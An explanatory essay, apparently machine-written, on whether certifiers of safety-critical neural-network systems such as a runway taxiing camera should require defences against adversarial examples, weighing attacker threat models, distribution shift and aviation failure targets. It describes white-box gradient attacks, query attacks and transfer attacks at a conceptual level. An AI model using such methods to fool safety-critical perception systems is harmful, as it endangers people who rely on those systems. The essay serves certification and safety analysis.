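# When certification of safety-critical AI should require defences against adversarial examples

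## Adversarial examples, distribution shift and certification

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. In a familiar case, a change to a photograph's pixels too faint for a person to notice makes an image classifier report a dog where it had reported a car. Researchers have produced such inputs for neural networks that handle images, speech, text and video. In certification, an independent body confirms in writing that a product meets stated requirements. Aircraft need certification, as do cars, machines and medical devices in various forms. As neural networks enter these products, certifiers have to decide whether to require defences against adversarial examples.

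Several research groups have built systems that steer a small aircraft along a runway using a forward-facing camera on its right wing. A neural network estimates from each image the aircraft's sideways offset from the centreline and its heading, the angle between its nose and the centreline. A simple controller converts these estimates into a steering command. The version in Valentin's *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2022), a master's thesis at ETH Zürich, covers offsets up to 10 m and headings up to 15° to either side, and has to reject images from outside that range. If the manufacturer shows that the system works in thousands of ordinary tests, should the certifier also ask for evidence that no slight, deliberate change to the image can steer the aircraft off the runway? But NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists lower accuracy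 and heavy computation among the drawbacks of the leading defences, and a less accurate runway camera is also a hazard.

### The formal definition

Write x for the image, as a list of numbers with one entry per pixel, and f for the model. A perturbation δ is a list of the same length that holds the change to each pixel. For a classifier that labels x correctly, x + δ is an adversarial example if

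f(x + δ) ≠ f(x) and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where ‖δ‖ is a norm, a measure of the size of the change, and ε is the largest size allowed. The runway network outputs numbers rather than labels, so the first condition becomes |f(x + δ) − f(x)| > τ, with τ the largest error the aircraft can tolerate. All the inputs within ε of x together form the norm ball around x. Serban, Poll and Visser (2020), in *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*, define the adversarial example through the smallest δ that changes the output. A certifier would more naturally fix ε and ask whether any δ inside the ball causes a failure.

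Two norms are the most common in the literature. The L2 norm is ordinary distance, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel.

A small image shows how the L-infinity and L2 norms differ. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020) shrinks the runway picture to 8 × 16 grey pixels, 128 in all, with values from 0 to 1. Changing every pixel by 0.028, some lighter and some darker, gives an L-infinity norm of 0.028, about seven steps on a 256-step grey scale, and an L2 norm of 0.028 × √128, or about 0.32. Changing only one pixel, by 0.32, gives the same L2 norm but an L-infinity norm about eleven times larger. An L-infinity limit of 0.028 therefore allows the faint change to the whole picture but forbids the larger change to one pixel, while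 an L2 limit of 0.32 allows both. Neither norm accounts for what the picture shows, so sliding the image sideways by one pixel can produce a large δ under either measure even though it barely alters the scene.

The figure of 0.028 comes from an experiment by Julian and colleagues. In 400 ordinary simulated runs, their controller brought the aircraft to an average of 0.29 m from the centreline within 20 seconds, and the worst run ended about 1 m off. They then used Marabou, a program that analyses neural networks mathematically, to compute for each image the permitted change that would push the rudder command furthest one way or the other. A second program searched for the most likely sequence of these changes that would end in failure, assuming that small disturbances are more likely than large ones. With a limit of 0.028 per pixel, the aircraft ended more than 10 m off the centreline after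 26 images, at one image a second. With a limit of 0.04, it took 11 images. At 0.027 the search found no failing sequence, though this does not prove that none exists. Julian and colleagues wanted the controller to cope with skid marks, puddles and spots of paint, and used small computed disturbances to look for its weak points, so they were not modelling an attacker either.

### What an attacker has to know

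An attacker, meaning anyone who deliberately tries to make the system fail, can find a harmful δ in several ways, which differ in the access they need.

With full access to the model (a white-box attack) the attacker can compute, for every pixel, whether making it lighter or darker increases the model's error. The simplest method, the fast gradient sign method, moves every pixel by ε in the harmful direction:

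δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL),

where L is the error and ∇ₓL is the list of its slopes, one per pixel. Projected gradient descent repeats the step and pulls the result back inside the norm ball each time. Few real attackers have this much knowledge. NIST's reason for studying the white-box case is that it tests a system against the worst attacker possible.

In a query attack, the attacker only needs to submit inputs and read the outputs. If the model returns confidence scores, the attacker can estimate the model's gradients by making small changes to the input and observing how the scores change. If it returns only a final answer, the attacker can still search along the boundary where that answer changes. According to NIST, recent methods typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries.

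An attacker can prepare a transfer attack without any access to the target model. The attacker trains a substitute model for the same task, runs a white-box attack on the substitute, and presents the resulting input to the real system. This often works because different models tend to learn similar decision boundaries. Serban and colleagues report that inputs built against a neural network can also cause errors in models of a quite different mathematical kind.

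### Failures with nobody behind them

Glare, rain, a dirty lens, a dead row of pixels or an airport missing from the training images can also make the same networks fail, without anyone intending it. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, searched for such conditions that made TaxiNet, an experimental runway camera system from Boeing, fail. They ran more than 4,000 simulations with random times of day, cloud, rain and starting positions, and checked whether the aircraft came within 1.5 m of the centreline inside ten seconds and stayed there. It did so in 55.2% of runs and left the runway entirely in 9.1%.

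The failures had ordinary causes. TaxiNet worked well in late morning but failed consistently in the dim light of early morning. The aircraft also veered off about 1,450 m along the runway, where another runway crosses and the painted lines disappear. On clear afternoons, TaxiNet's performance fluctuated. The team suspected the aircraft's own shadow, and the fluctuations stopped when they turned off shadows in the simulator. Retraining on a more varied set of images, no larger than the old one, raised the success rate to 83% and cut runway departures to 0.6%, though TaxiNet still had trouble at the crossing. Fremont and colleagues stress that such failures could easily arise in the real world, "unlike pixel-level adversarial examples".

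Other simulations of runway cameras have found causes that are harder to guess. In *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022), a runway marking threw off the network's estimate in the morning but not at night, although one would expect a camera to do worse at night. When the researchers pasted the bright morning marking into a night image and dimmed it step by step, the error shrank as the marking faded. In *SAVER* (2024), random noise on every pixel was enough to keep an aircraft that started 5 m off centre from reaching the required 90% likelihood of being within 1 m of the centreline after 100 m of taxiing. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out more generally that people cannot always tell by intuition which inputs will be unfamiliar to a model.

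### Distribution shift and the i.i.d. assumption

Testing a learned model on a sample of inputs rests on an assumption about where inputs come from. Suppose that every input, in training, in testing and in use, comes independently from one fixed probability distribution D. This is the i.i.d. assumption, short for "independent and identically distributed". Under it, the number that matters is the expected loss,

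r(f) = E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎∼D [ℓ(f(x), y)],

the model's average error over everything D can produce, weighted by how often D produces it. Nobody knows D, so nobody can compute r(f) directly. But the average error on a large enough test set comes close to it with high probability, and that licenses a certifier to reason from the test to the product.

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a model meets in use and those used to train and test it. Once there is a shift, the test result guarantees nothing about performance in service. The 55.2% for TaxiNet, for example, holds for a D with starting times spread evenly from 6 am to 6 pm, rain in a third of runs, and starting positions up to 8 m and 30° off. An operator that flies mostly at noon would get a different figure. The assumption that inputs are drawn independently is also a problem, because successive frames share the same sun and tarmac,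 so bad frames usually occur together.

An attacker violates the assumption more severely than any weather does. Glare occurs with some frequency, even if nobody has measured it, but an attacker does not draw inputs from D and can present an image that D would almost never produce on every approach.

Engineers limit ordinary shift by fixing an operational design domain, which is the stated set of conditions, such as weather, light, location and speed, in which a system is approved to work. For the runway camera, it would include Valentin's limits on offset and heading, named airports and hours of daylight. The manufacturer then has to test throughout that domain, and the system has to detect when it has left the domain. This helps with shadows and crossings but does much less against adversarial examples, because an image can show an approved runway at noon in clear weather, with the aircraft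 2 m off centre, and still carry a harmful change of 0.028 in every pixel.

### What a certification protocol asks for

A certification protocol sets out the requirements a system must meet, and the evidence needed to show that it meets them, before approval. For conventional software, much of that evidence concerns the code. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, includes a criterion that requires developers to test every condition that contributes to a decision in the program. Little of a neural network can be tested this way, because its behaviour is learned from training data and encoded in thousands or millions of numerical weights. Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021) reviewed 217 papers in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* and concluded that a specification now has to cover the data and the training process too. They found that no standard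 specifically for certifying machine learning had yet been released. The closest fit for TaxiNet's shadow problem was SOTIF, a road-vehicle standard for hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system meets a situation its designers did not foresee.

Aviation also sets numerical targets, and the worse the outcome of a failure, the rarer it has to be. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration for large aeroplanes, gives these values:

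| Class of failure | Typical effect | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin | On the order of 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | On the order of 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | On the order of 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | On the order of 10⁻⁹ or less |

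The 10⁻⁹ figure goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s the British aviation authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours, or 10⁻⁶. It estimated that the aircraft's systems caused roughly a tenth of them, which left 10⁻⁷ for all systems together. Checking that total hazard by hazard proved impractical, so the authority assumed at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of 10⁻⁹. The FAA treats this rough figure with some caution. Meeting it is not sufficient if experience indicates that the failure can happen. No single failure is allowed to be catastrophic, whatever its probability. The numbers apply only to "statistically controllable" hazards.

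### Why safety and security are separate

That last restriction excludes attackers. Safety means freedom from harm caused by faults and accidents, while protection against deliberate interference is called security. The FAA's safety guidance counts gusts, lightning and bird strikes as external events but excludes sabotage and similar intentional acts.

When parts wear out independently, engineers can multiply their failure rates, so two channels that each fail once in 100,000 hours will rarely fail in the same hour. Attacks have no such rate, because an attacker can pick the worst moment, try repeatedly, and target both channels at once. Transfer attacks make this a practical concern for neural networks. The same image may fool two separately trained networks, in which case the second adds much less protection than engineers would calculate by multiplying failure rates.

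Security engineers therefore start from a threat model, a written statement of what an attacker wants, knows, can reach and can change. The FAA's *Equipment, Systems, and Network Information Security Protection* (2024), a proposed rule, called the existing airworthiness regulations "inadequate and inappropriate" for the cybersecurity weaknesses of connected aircraft. It would require manufacturers to carry out a separate security risk analysis, in which they identify the threats, assess how severe their effects are and how likely someone is to exploit them, and then reduce the risk as necessary. The proposed rule covers "intentional unauthorized electronic interactions", which excludes physical attacks. A misleading pattern painted on the tarmac would seem to fall outside the rule because it is physical, and outside the safety guidance because it is deliberate.

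### The possible answers

The certifier of the runway camera could require defences against adversarial examples in every case, on the grounds that the weakness is a defect in the model regardless of who or what triggers it. This requirement makes most sense if harmful perturbations also occur by chance, or if the defences improve performance in glare and shadow. Serban and colleagues give this view some support, since they count a model's lack of robustness as a reason to study adversarial examples, apart from any attacker.

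The opposite policy is never to require defences against adversarial examples, and to rely on guards, locks and network security to stop attackers. Its safety depends on those barriers holding for as long as the aircraft flies, and on attack methods that nobody has yet published.

A certifier could also require action against adversarial examples only where the threat model includes an attacker. Valentin takes this position because adversarial examples, he argues, violate the i.i.d. assumption and so hardly ever occur naturally. The approach depends on that claim being true and on the threat assessment being good.

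Or the certifier could demand different evidence under each assumption. Every system would need failure rates measured across its operational design domain. Where an attack is realistic, the system would also need proof or testing against the worst input that the attacker in the threat model could produce.

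## The argument that defences are needed only against an attacker

Valentin begins with a concession. At first sight, he writes, an adversarial example looks like an inherent failure of the model, and a certifier could demand that a certified model resist all of them. He then argues that no such demand makes sense unless someone is trying to attack. The argument takes up less than a page of his thesis. In numbered steps:

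1. Training searches for the model with the lowest average error over examples that come independently from one fixed distribution, D.
2. An adversarial example comes from careful construction and not from a random draw, so it violates the i.i.d. assumption.
3. The images that a system meets in ordinary use are random draws from D.
4. In ordinary use, therefore, adversarial examples turn up never, or "only with minimal likelihood".
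5. Without an attacker, then, nobody needs to prevent adversarial examples or defend against them.

Valentin labels the claim about ordinary images as an assumption. In his conclusions for certification he leaves the assumption out, and writes that attacks need careful construction and "do not typically arise naturally". That is a claim about frequency. It may well be true, but it needs measurements to support it, and he offers only the i.i.d. reasoning.

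### Ordinary inputs violate the i.i.d. assumption too

The argument is strongest as a point about testing. If ordinary inputs come from D, the expected loss r(f) already counts every error that ordinary use can produce. Suppose an image that resembles an adversarial example turns up by chance once in a million frames. Any error on such images is included in r(f) at that rate, so a certifier who has accepted the model's average error has already accepted those errors, and a separate requirement would be redundant.

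The argument then depends on whether images in service come from D, and often they do not. Elsewhere, Valentin does not assume that they do, since much of his framework consists of methods for detecting images from outside the training distribution.

He credits the i.i.d. point to Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, who made it in *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021), a review of how machine learning could use knowledge of cause and effect. They write that attacks "clearly constitute violations of the i.i.d. assumption", but they also list many violations that involve no attacker, such as camera blur, sensor noise, image compression, a rotated object and a new viewpoint. One of their examples is a system for detecting diabetic eye disease that was less accurate because of social and economic conditions in clinics in Thailand. They add that the interventions that change a distribution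 "do not need to be deliberate actions". *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019) gives one natural and one artificial case: a vision system fails to recognise a cow because the cow is on a beach, and misreads a traffic sign because of carefully chosen noise. According to *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey of the same field, the i.i.d. assumption has been called "the big lie in machine learning".

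Schölkopf and colleagues do not conclude that attacks can be left aside. They call for a kind of learning that does not rest on the i.i.d. assumption at all, and would replace it with a weaker one: the data in use may come from a different distribution, as long as mostly the same causal mechanisms produce it. In place of the average error over D, they consider the worst average error over a whole set of distributions 𝒫:

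R(f) = max over P in 𝒫 of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎∼P [ℓ(f(x), y)].

The same formula covers attacks and natural changes, depending on what 𝒫 contains. If 𝒫 contains everything an attacker might present, minimising R(f) becomes adversarial training, in which developers train the model on attacked inputs. If it contains changes of weather, place and viewpoint, minimising R(f) produces a model that copes with ordinary distribution shift. The certifier has to decide what 𝒫 should contain. An input that violates the i.i.d. assumption shows only that D alone was too narrow.

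So the violation occurs in nature as well as in attacks. If a manufacturer could cite it as a reason not to deal with adversarial examples, it could also cite it as a reason not to deal with glare, and no certifier would accept that.

The conclusion still stands, because the objection does not show that nature produces adversarial examples. Glare is an untargeted shift, whereas *Causality for Machine Learning* describes adversarial noise as "tiny but targeted violations" of the assumption. There is some evidence that this difference matters in practice. Serban, Poll and Visser (2018) report in *Adversarial Examples*, a survey that preceded their 2020 one, that common techniques for coping with ordinary shift do not help against adversarial examples.

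Valentin's argument can still work if its middle premise is replaced with a different one, that ordinary processes do not choose changes by their effect on the model, and that harmful changes are so rare among all possible small changes that these processes hardly ever produce one. This version no longer depends on the i.i.d. assumption, but it does depend on how rarely ordinary processes produce harmful changes.

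### "Minimal likelihood" needs a number

An event with a probability of one in a million per flight hour would appear never to happen in testing. But that probability is ten times the limit that aviation guidance sets for hazardous failures, and a thousand times the limit for catastrophic ones.

Ordinary testing does not close that gap. If a system completes n independent runs without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below roughly 3/n. The 400 uneventful runs by Julian and colleagues therefore put the probability of leaving the runway below about 0.75% per run, under the simulated conditions. Showing that it is below one in ten million would take about 30 million runs without a failure.

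Valentin's argument has some support here, because a single bad image rarely causes an accident. Julian and colleagues needed a series of harmful images in a row to cause one. If chance disturbances were independent from one image to the next, such a series would be extremely unlikely. But they are not always independent. A scratch on the lens, for example, affects every image.

The comparison with the target shows only that a certifier cannot yet use "minimal" as a finding, since the same probability might be acceptable for a display that advises a pilot and unacceptable for a system that steers. The comparison does not make natural adversarial examples any more likely.

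### What robustness costs

Valentin further supports his argument by disputing the idea that adversarial examples are a defect. According to research he cites from 2019, they may be inevitable, and making a model robust can reduce its accuracy on ordinary inputs.

Ilyas and colleagues, whose phrase "features, not bugs" Valentin quotes, altered images so that a network misclassified each one, then trained a new network only on the altered images, labelled with the first network's wrong answers. The new network did far better than chance on ordinary, correctly labelled images. The faint patterns that fool a network must therefore carry real information about the classes, and training for accuracy alone rewards their use. Tsipras and colleagues constructed a simple mathematical case in which no model can be both nearly perfect on ordinary inputs and robust. One feature usually agrees with the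 right answer and is hard to disturb. Many others agree with it only slightly more often than not, and a tiny change can reverse them. A model that combines these weak features is almost always right on ordinary inputs, but a small attack reverses all of them together.

Raghunathan and colleagues found that the conflict between accuracy and robustness can arise simply from a shortage of training data, even when a model exists that does well on both. Extra unlabelled data removed most of the conflict, which suggests that it is not inevitable.

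The later evidence is also mixed. In their 2020 survey, Serban and colleagues thought the trade-off seemed inherent in the algorithms and training methods used until then. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a review of networks with a built-in limit on their sensitivity, gives more recent figures for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Ordinary networks classify well over 95% of its unaltered images correctly. The best accuracy under attack is 74%, which required 300 million artificially generated training images, compared with 50,000 in the original set. The researchers who achieved this expect their approach to level off near 90%, and closing the gap would take about a billion times as much computation. For networks with mathematical guarantees, doubling the training data adds about five percentage points of guaranteed accuracy, and settings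 that extend the guarantee to larger changes further reduce accuracy on unaltered images.

None of these figures comes from a runway camera, which estimates two numbers in a restricted set of conditions. In theory, the trade-off need not arise there. Brau and colleagues explain that networks with limited sensitivity can approximate any function with a single output, if the function is no more sensitive than the limit. Proofs about approximation do not establish whether engineers could train such a network for a runway without losing accuracy.

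Inevitability, in any case, is a weak reason to waive a requirement. Metal fatigue is inevitable too, and certifiers have plenty to say about it. The cost in accuracy is a much better reason. Let q be the probability per flight hour that a small harmful perturbation causes a failure, s the share of those failures that a defence prevents, and Δ the increase in ordinary failures because the defended model is less accurate. The defence makes the aircraft safer only if

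s · q > Δ.

Without an attacker, q may be so small that even a slight loss of accuracy outweighs the benefit of a defence, whereas with a capable attacker q could be close to one on the chosen flight. This difference supports Valentin's policy better than the i.i.d. argument does. The policy would no longer hold if a defence left accuracy unchanged or improved performance in glare, because Δ would then be zero or negative and there would be no loss of accuracy to weigh against the benefit.

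### Possible attacks and likely attacks

In *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023), the philosopher Jonathan Vandenburgh arrives at much the same policy from the theory of knowledge. He asks when the user of a model can know that its output is correct, and argues that a high success rate is not enough. Someone who reads 8:14 from a stopped clock, when the time happens to be 8:14, has a true belief but does not know the time, because the belief could easily have been false. Knowledge also requires what philosophers call safety, in a sense unrelated to the engineering one. A belief is safe if it is true in all the nearby possible situations in which the person would still hold it.

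Which situations count as nearby depends on the surroundings. Vandenburgh imagines a model that detects Covid reliably but also mistakes SARS for Covid. The model's Covid diagnoses can provide knowledge where SARS is very rare, but the same model's diagnoses cannot do so in a hospital with many SARS patients, even when they are right, because the patient could easily have had SARS instead.

He treats adversarial examples the same way. A determined deceiver can fool people too. A zoo could disguise mules as zebras and hardly any visitor would notice, but visitors to an ordinary zoo still know that they are looking at zebras, because such a disguise is unlikely. By the same reasoning, a model's vulnerability matters only if the model operates where an attack is "sufficiently likely", and an operator can then harden the model or keep attackers away from the system.

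Vandenburgh allows an exception where nobody can secure the inputs and the attackers are likely to be sophisticated, as with facial recognition on social media. In those cases the model itself may have to be robust. An airport can only partly secure the inputs to a runway camera, since it can fence off the runway but can't control everything in the camera's view.

This version does not depend on the i.i.d. assumption, so the objections to that step do not apply to it. It also exposes another weakness of the norm ball as a measure of risk, which is that a small ε is a poor guide to how easily a change could happen. If someone hacks the hospital's records and replaces an X-ray with an exact copy of another patient's, the distance between the two pictures is zero, even though a great deal about the world would have to be different for this to happen.

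The argument is incomplete as a basis for certification because it does not quantify "could not easily have been false". Vandenburgh suggests that a possibility is nearby if its probability exceeds some threshold, but he does not specify the threshold. People ordinarily claim to know things even when their chance of being wrong is far higher than one in a billion, so a standard taken from everyday knowledge is probably too lenient for an aircraft. His reasoning also implies that an approval can go out of date. If attacks became common five years after certification, users of the unchanged model could no longer rely even on its correct outputs.

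### A defect whatever the cause

Others think the weakness matters even without an attacker, because it is already in the model. Brau and colleagues use the word "attack" only for brevity and remark that "nothing in what follows requires intent". They treat an adversarial example as the worst case of a noisy input. In their example, an ordinary network classified a CIFAR-10 photograph correctly, with a seemingly comfortable lead of 10.2 over the nearest rival class, but a change with an L2 norm of about 0.07 eliminated that lead. Spread evenly over the picture's 3,072 numbers, that change would be about a third of one step on a 256-step scale. A network with limited sensitivity kept its answer for every change with an L2 norm up to 0.24.

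They argue that this matters in safety-critical systems because of the limits of testing. Testing against a set of known disturbances shows how the system copes with those disturbances and guarantees nothing about any other, whereas a bound on the worst case covers them all. This is an advantage with or without an attacker. But they also note that a system rarely meets such perturbations by chance unless they are fairly large, which is close to what Valentin says. They explain, too, that the guarantee shows only that an answer is stable, and a wrong answer can be stable. At the runway crossing where TaxiNet's estimates went wrong, a guarantee of this kind could have certified a bad estimate.

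Schölkopf and colleagues leave open whether the steep slopes that attacks exploit are a property of the function that the model has to learn or "a defect of the approximation".

Industry has taken a firmer position. In *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, a white paper by engineers from Airbus, Renault, Thales, the French railways and other organisations, Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) put cybersecurity outside their scope, so they set aside attacks that corrupt training data and attempts to copy a model. They kept adversarial examples because they connect them with local robustness, the property that inputs very close together get the same answer, which they say critical systems must have. They list sensor noise, invalid data from a failing sensor and maliciously altered pixels together, and want the model to withstand all of them. As they cite it, the DO-178C standard already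 defines robustness as continuing to operate correctly despite abnormal inputs and conditions, whatever produced them.

The white paper is less demanding than this suggests. It calls for evidence in proportion to the risk. For the more critical functions, it asks engineers to quantify or bound the effect of poor robustness on the system's reliability, so how often poor robustness causes a failure still matters. It also reports that new attacks had broken each published defence within weeks. If a certifier had demanded robustness to every attack in 2021, no manufacturer could have shown it.

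Serban and colleagues do not fit neatly into either camp. In 2018 they classed small perturbations, such as those from sensor wear, as a matter of robustness, "sometimes mistakenly called safety", rather than security. They argued that an attacker often has little reason to keep a change small. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover or remove the sign. This is nearly the opposite of Valentin's position, since it makes tiny perturbations more interesting as a test of the model than as a means of attack.

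They regard safety as a property of the whole system, however, so they do not conclude that every fragile model is unsafe. A bank's credit model can be sensitive to adversarial examples and still be safe to operate if an employee checks its decisions. In the 2020 survey, Serban and colleagues give the example of a car that compares the signs it detects with a map and so catches a misread sign before it causes harm. They add that a perturbation may be common in one operating environment and never appear in another, so a judgement about safety has to start from the environment.

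The weakness belongs to the model, and there is good reason to measure it even if nobody will ever exploit it. But a defect becomes a hazard only if something in service triggers it, which seems to limit the defect view. Aircraft engineers accept small cracks in metal because they know what loads the part will carry and how fast a crack will grow under them. Anyone judging whether a model's weakness to perturbations is tolerable would need equivalent knowledge.

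### Faults that behave like traitors

Avionics has a precedent for designing against malicious behaviour where nobody expects an attacker. In the Byzantine generals problem, several generals must agree on a plan by exchanging messages, but some of them are traitors who may send different messages to different colleagues. In an aircraft, redundant computers must agree on, say, a sensor reading, and a faulty computer that sends different values to different neighbours can prevent agreement even though the others are working perfectly. Tolerating m such faulty computers takes at least 3m + 1 computers in total, or four to tolerate one, unless the messages carry signatures that a faulty computer cannot forge.

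Many engineers doubted that Byzantine faults, in which a component gives conflicting information to different receivers, were real, because computers have no motive to deceive. Driscoll and colleagues (2003) tried to persuade them in *Byzantine Fault Tolerance, from Theory to Reality* with failures observed in actual systems. The mechanism can be very simple. A marginal circuit puts out a voltage halfway between the levels for 0 and 1, and one receiver reads it as 0 while another reads it as 1.

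Aviation engineers design for the worst case even when there is no attacker. They assume the most damaging behaviour a faulty part could show because they cannot list all the ways it might fail. This precedent is a counterexample to one form of Valentin's inference, that nobody needs to design for the worst case if there is no attacker.

Adversarial examples do not necessarily deserve the same treatment as Byzantine faults. Protection against Byzantine faults requires extra hardware and communication, but it does not make the computers worse at their ordinary work, whereas robust training may make a neural network worse at its own. It also relies on most of the computers working correctly, while a harmful image reaches every channel that views the same scene. Driscoll and colleagues could also point to a physical cause of Byzantine faults. The equivalent evidence for a runway camera would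 be a smear, scratch or sensor fault that by chance produces one of the few patterns that steer the aircraft off the runway.

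## How often adversarial examples arise without an attacker

A short calculation gives the rate at which random pixel noise produces a harmful change. No formula covers everyday changes such as a shifted camera or a flashing light, so researchers have had to test each kind separately.

### Random noise and a flat boundary

An image made of d numbers is a point in a space of d dimensions. A boundary separates the images the model gets right from those it gets wrong. For the runway network, "wrong" means off by more than the tolerance τ. Let r be the L2 distance from an image to the nearest point on the boundary. An attacker who knows the model can cause an error with a change barely longer than r, made straight towards that point. This direction is written as w, a list of d numbers with length 1.

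Now suppose that nobody attacks, but the camera adds noise n. Each number in the image shifts by its own random amount, which follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. If the boundary is flat, the noisy image ends up on the wrong side when the noise has carried it at least r in the direction w:

w · n = w₁n₁ + w₂n₂ + … + w_d n_d ≥ r.

A weighted sum of independent Gaussian amounts is also Gaussian, and because w has length 1, its standard deviation is again σ. Therefore

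P(failure) = Φ(−r/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z.

This formula does not depend on the number of dimensions, d, but the length of the noise does. The noise n has d components whose squares average σ², so its length is typically σ√d. Almost all of that length is parallel to the boundary and does not move the input closer to it.

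A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size for image classifiers, has three colour values per pixel, so d is 150,528 and √d is about 388. If σ is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is heavy grain (about 25 steps out of 256), the noise has a typical length of 38.8. If r is 0.5, the failure probability is Φ(−5), or about 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ per frame. A camera that takes 30 frames a second takes 108,000 an hour, so with independent noise in every frame the model misreads about 0.03 frames an hour, or one every 32 hours.

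The aviation figure for catastrophic failures is 10⁻⁹ an hour, and meeting it requires a probability per frame of about 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁵. Φ reaches that value at −7.66, so r has to be about 0.77.

| Distance r to the boundary | Misread frames per hour | Typical noise length divided by r |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 146 | 129 |
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 78 |
| 0.77 | 10⁻⁹ | 50 |
| 1.0 | 8 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 39 |

An attacker's change of length 0.77 is still some 50 times shorter than typical noise. Spread evenly over the image, it would alter each value by half a step on the 256-step scale, which nobody could see. The same model can therefore meet aviation's strictest numerical requirement under heavy random noise and fail under an invisible change.

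Random noise is very unlikely to produce that invisible change. A random change twice as long as the attacker's would cross the boundary only if its component in one particular direction, out of 150,528 independent ones, were at least half its total length. The probability of that is below 10⁻⁹⁰⁰⁰. When noise does cause a failure, it is because the noise is so large that even its small component towards the boundary is enough to cross it.

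The failure rate is also extremely sensitive to both the distance to the boundary and the strength of the noise. Moving the boundary from 0.5 to 0.77 away cuts the rate by a factor of about 30 million, but increasing the noise by half, to σ = 0.15, brings it back to roughly half its original value. If the noise is weak enough, even a fragile model will rarely fail by chance. Brau and colleagues describe a CIFAR-10 photograph that changed class under an L2 change of about 0.07. If the boundary were flat, the model would still meet a target of 10⁻⁹ failures an hour on that photograph as long as σ stayed below 0.009, a little over two brightness levels in an 8-bit image.

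### What the calculation leaves out

Each image has its own distance r from the boundary, and the images closest to it cause most of the failures. If one frame in a hundred lies 0.3 from the boundary, those frames alone produce about 1.5 misreadings an hour. The average distance is therefore of little use to a certifier, who needs to know about the worst few per cent of scenes.

The frames are not independent either. If each noise pattern lasts for one second, there are 3,600 patterns an hour instead of 108,000, and at r = 0.5 the number of failures falls to about 0.001 an hour. But each failure then lasts for 30 consecutive frames.

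This changes the value of filtering over time, in which the system ignores an error unless it persists. With independent noise, a rule that requires the same error in three successive frames would reduce 0.03 failures an hour to less than 10⁻¹⁴, without any change to the model. With a pattern that lasts a second, the rule would achieve nothing. A manufacturer who claims credit for a filter should have to show how long real disturbances last. (The aviation limits apply to failures of the aircraft's functions rather than to single misread frames.)

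A curved boundary can make the estimate wrong in either direction. If the misclassified images near r form only a small pocket, noise will hit them less often than the formula predicts. But if the boundary surrounds the image at a distance of 30, the formula would put the failure rate at practically zero, even though noise with a typical length of 38.8 would carry almost every frame outside the boundary. A proof that no error lies within some small distance of an image does not, on its own, bound the failure rate under noise.

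The assumption that matters most for everyday use is that the noise has no preferred direction. Suppose the disturbance is instead one fixed pattern, such as a streak of glare, again with length 38.8. It crosses a flat boundary at 0.77 if only 2% of its length is in the direction w. A pattern unrelated to the model would typically have about a quarter of one per cent in that direction, so the glare needs only about eight times the alignment expected by chance. That seems quite plausible, because a vision model learns to respond to edges, brightness and colour, and glare changes all of them.

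### Distances in trained networks

Trained networks behave much like classifiers with a flat decision boundary, at least when the noise is random. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that if the boundary curves only slightly, a change in a random direction must be about √d times as long as the worst-case change to flip the label, where d is the number of input dimensions. For photographs from ImageNet, a standard image dataset, that factor is about 400.

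They also studied what they call semi-random noise, in which m of d directions are chosen at random and an attacker then searches for the most harmful combination of those m. The length of the change needed falls to √(d/m) times the worst case, so an attacker who controls a random 1% of the directions needs a change only ten times longer than the worst case. In one demonstration, the permitted changes were faint copies of a few printed words, and a combination too weak to see changed the network's answer to "pineapple".

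To check the formula, Fawzi and colleagues measured the shortest harmful changes on 1,000 images for each of four combinations of network and data set. The average ratio was within 10% of the prediction in every case. However, the measurements stop at m = d/100, where the factor is ten. The factor of 400 for fully random noise is based on the theorem and on how flat the boundaries look in two-dimensional slices. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓₚ and Gaussian noise* (Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018), a follow-up paper, extended the analysis to noise that affects only some values, to rounding errors and to correlated Gaussian noise. The bounds again predicted the behaviour of trained networks well.

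Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used the flat-boundary formula in reverse. If a model misclassifies a share μ of the noisy copies of an image, the boundary should lie at

r = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. With 1% errors at σ = 0.1, that gives 0.23. Noise of this strength on a CIFAR-10 picture has a typical length of 5.54, so an error lies more than 20 times closer to the picture than a typical noisy copy does.

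For each test image, the team found the noise level that produced a 1% error rate, then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent. They did this with ordinary networks and with networks trained on noisy or attacked images. Most results were close to the prediction for a flat decision boundary. The adversarially trained network deviated most, and its nearest errors were further away than predicted.

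Single images can deviate far more. An ImageNet network classified 0.1% of copies of one panda photograph as a miniature poodle when noise with σ = 0.08 was added. The formula puts the nearest "poodle" error at a distance of 0.246, and the search found one at 0.189. When the attack could aim for any wrong label, it found an error at 0.024, so an estimate of the attacker's reach based on the poodle errors would have been about ten times too large.

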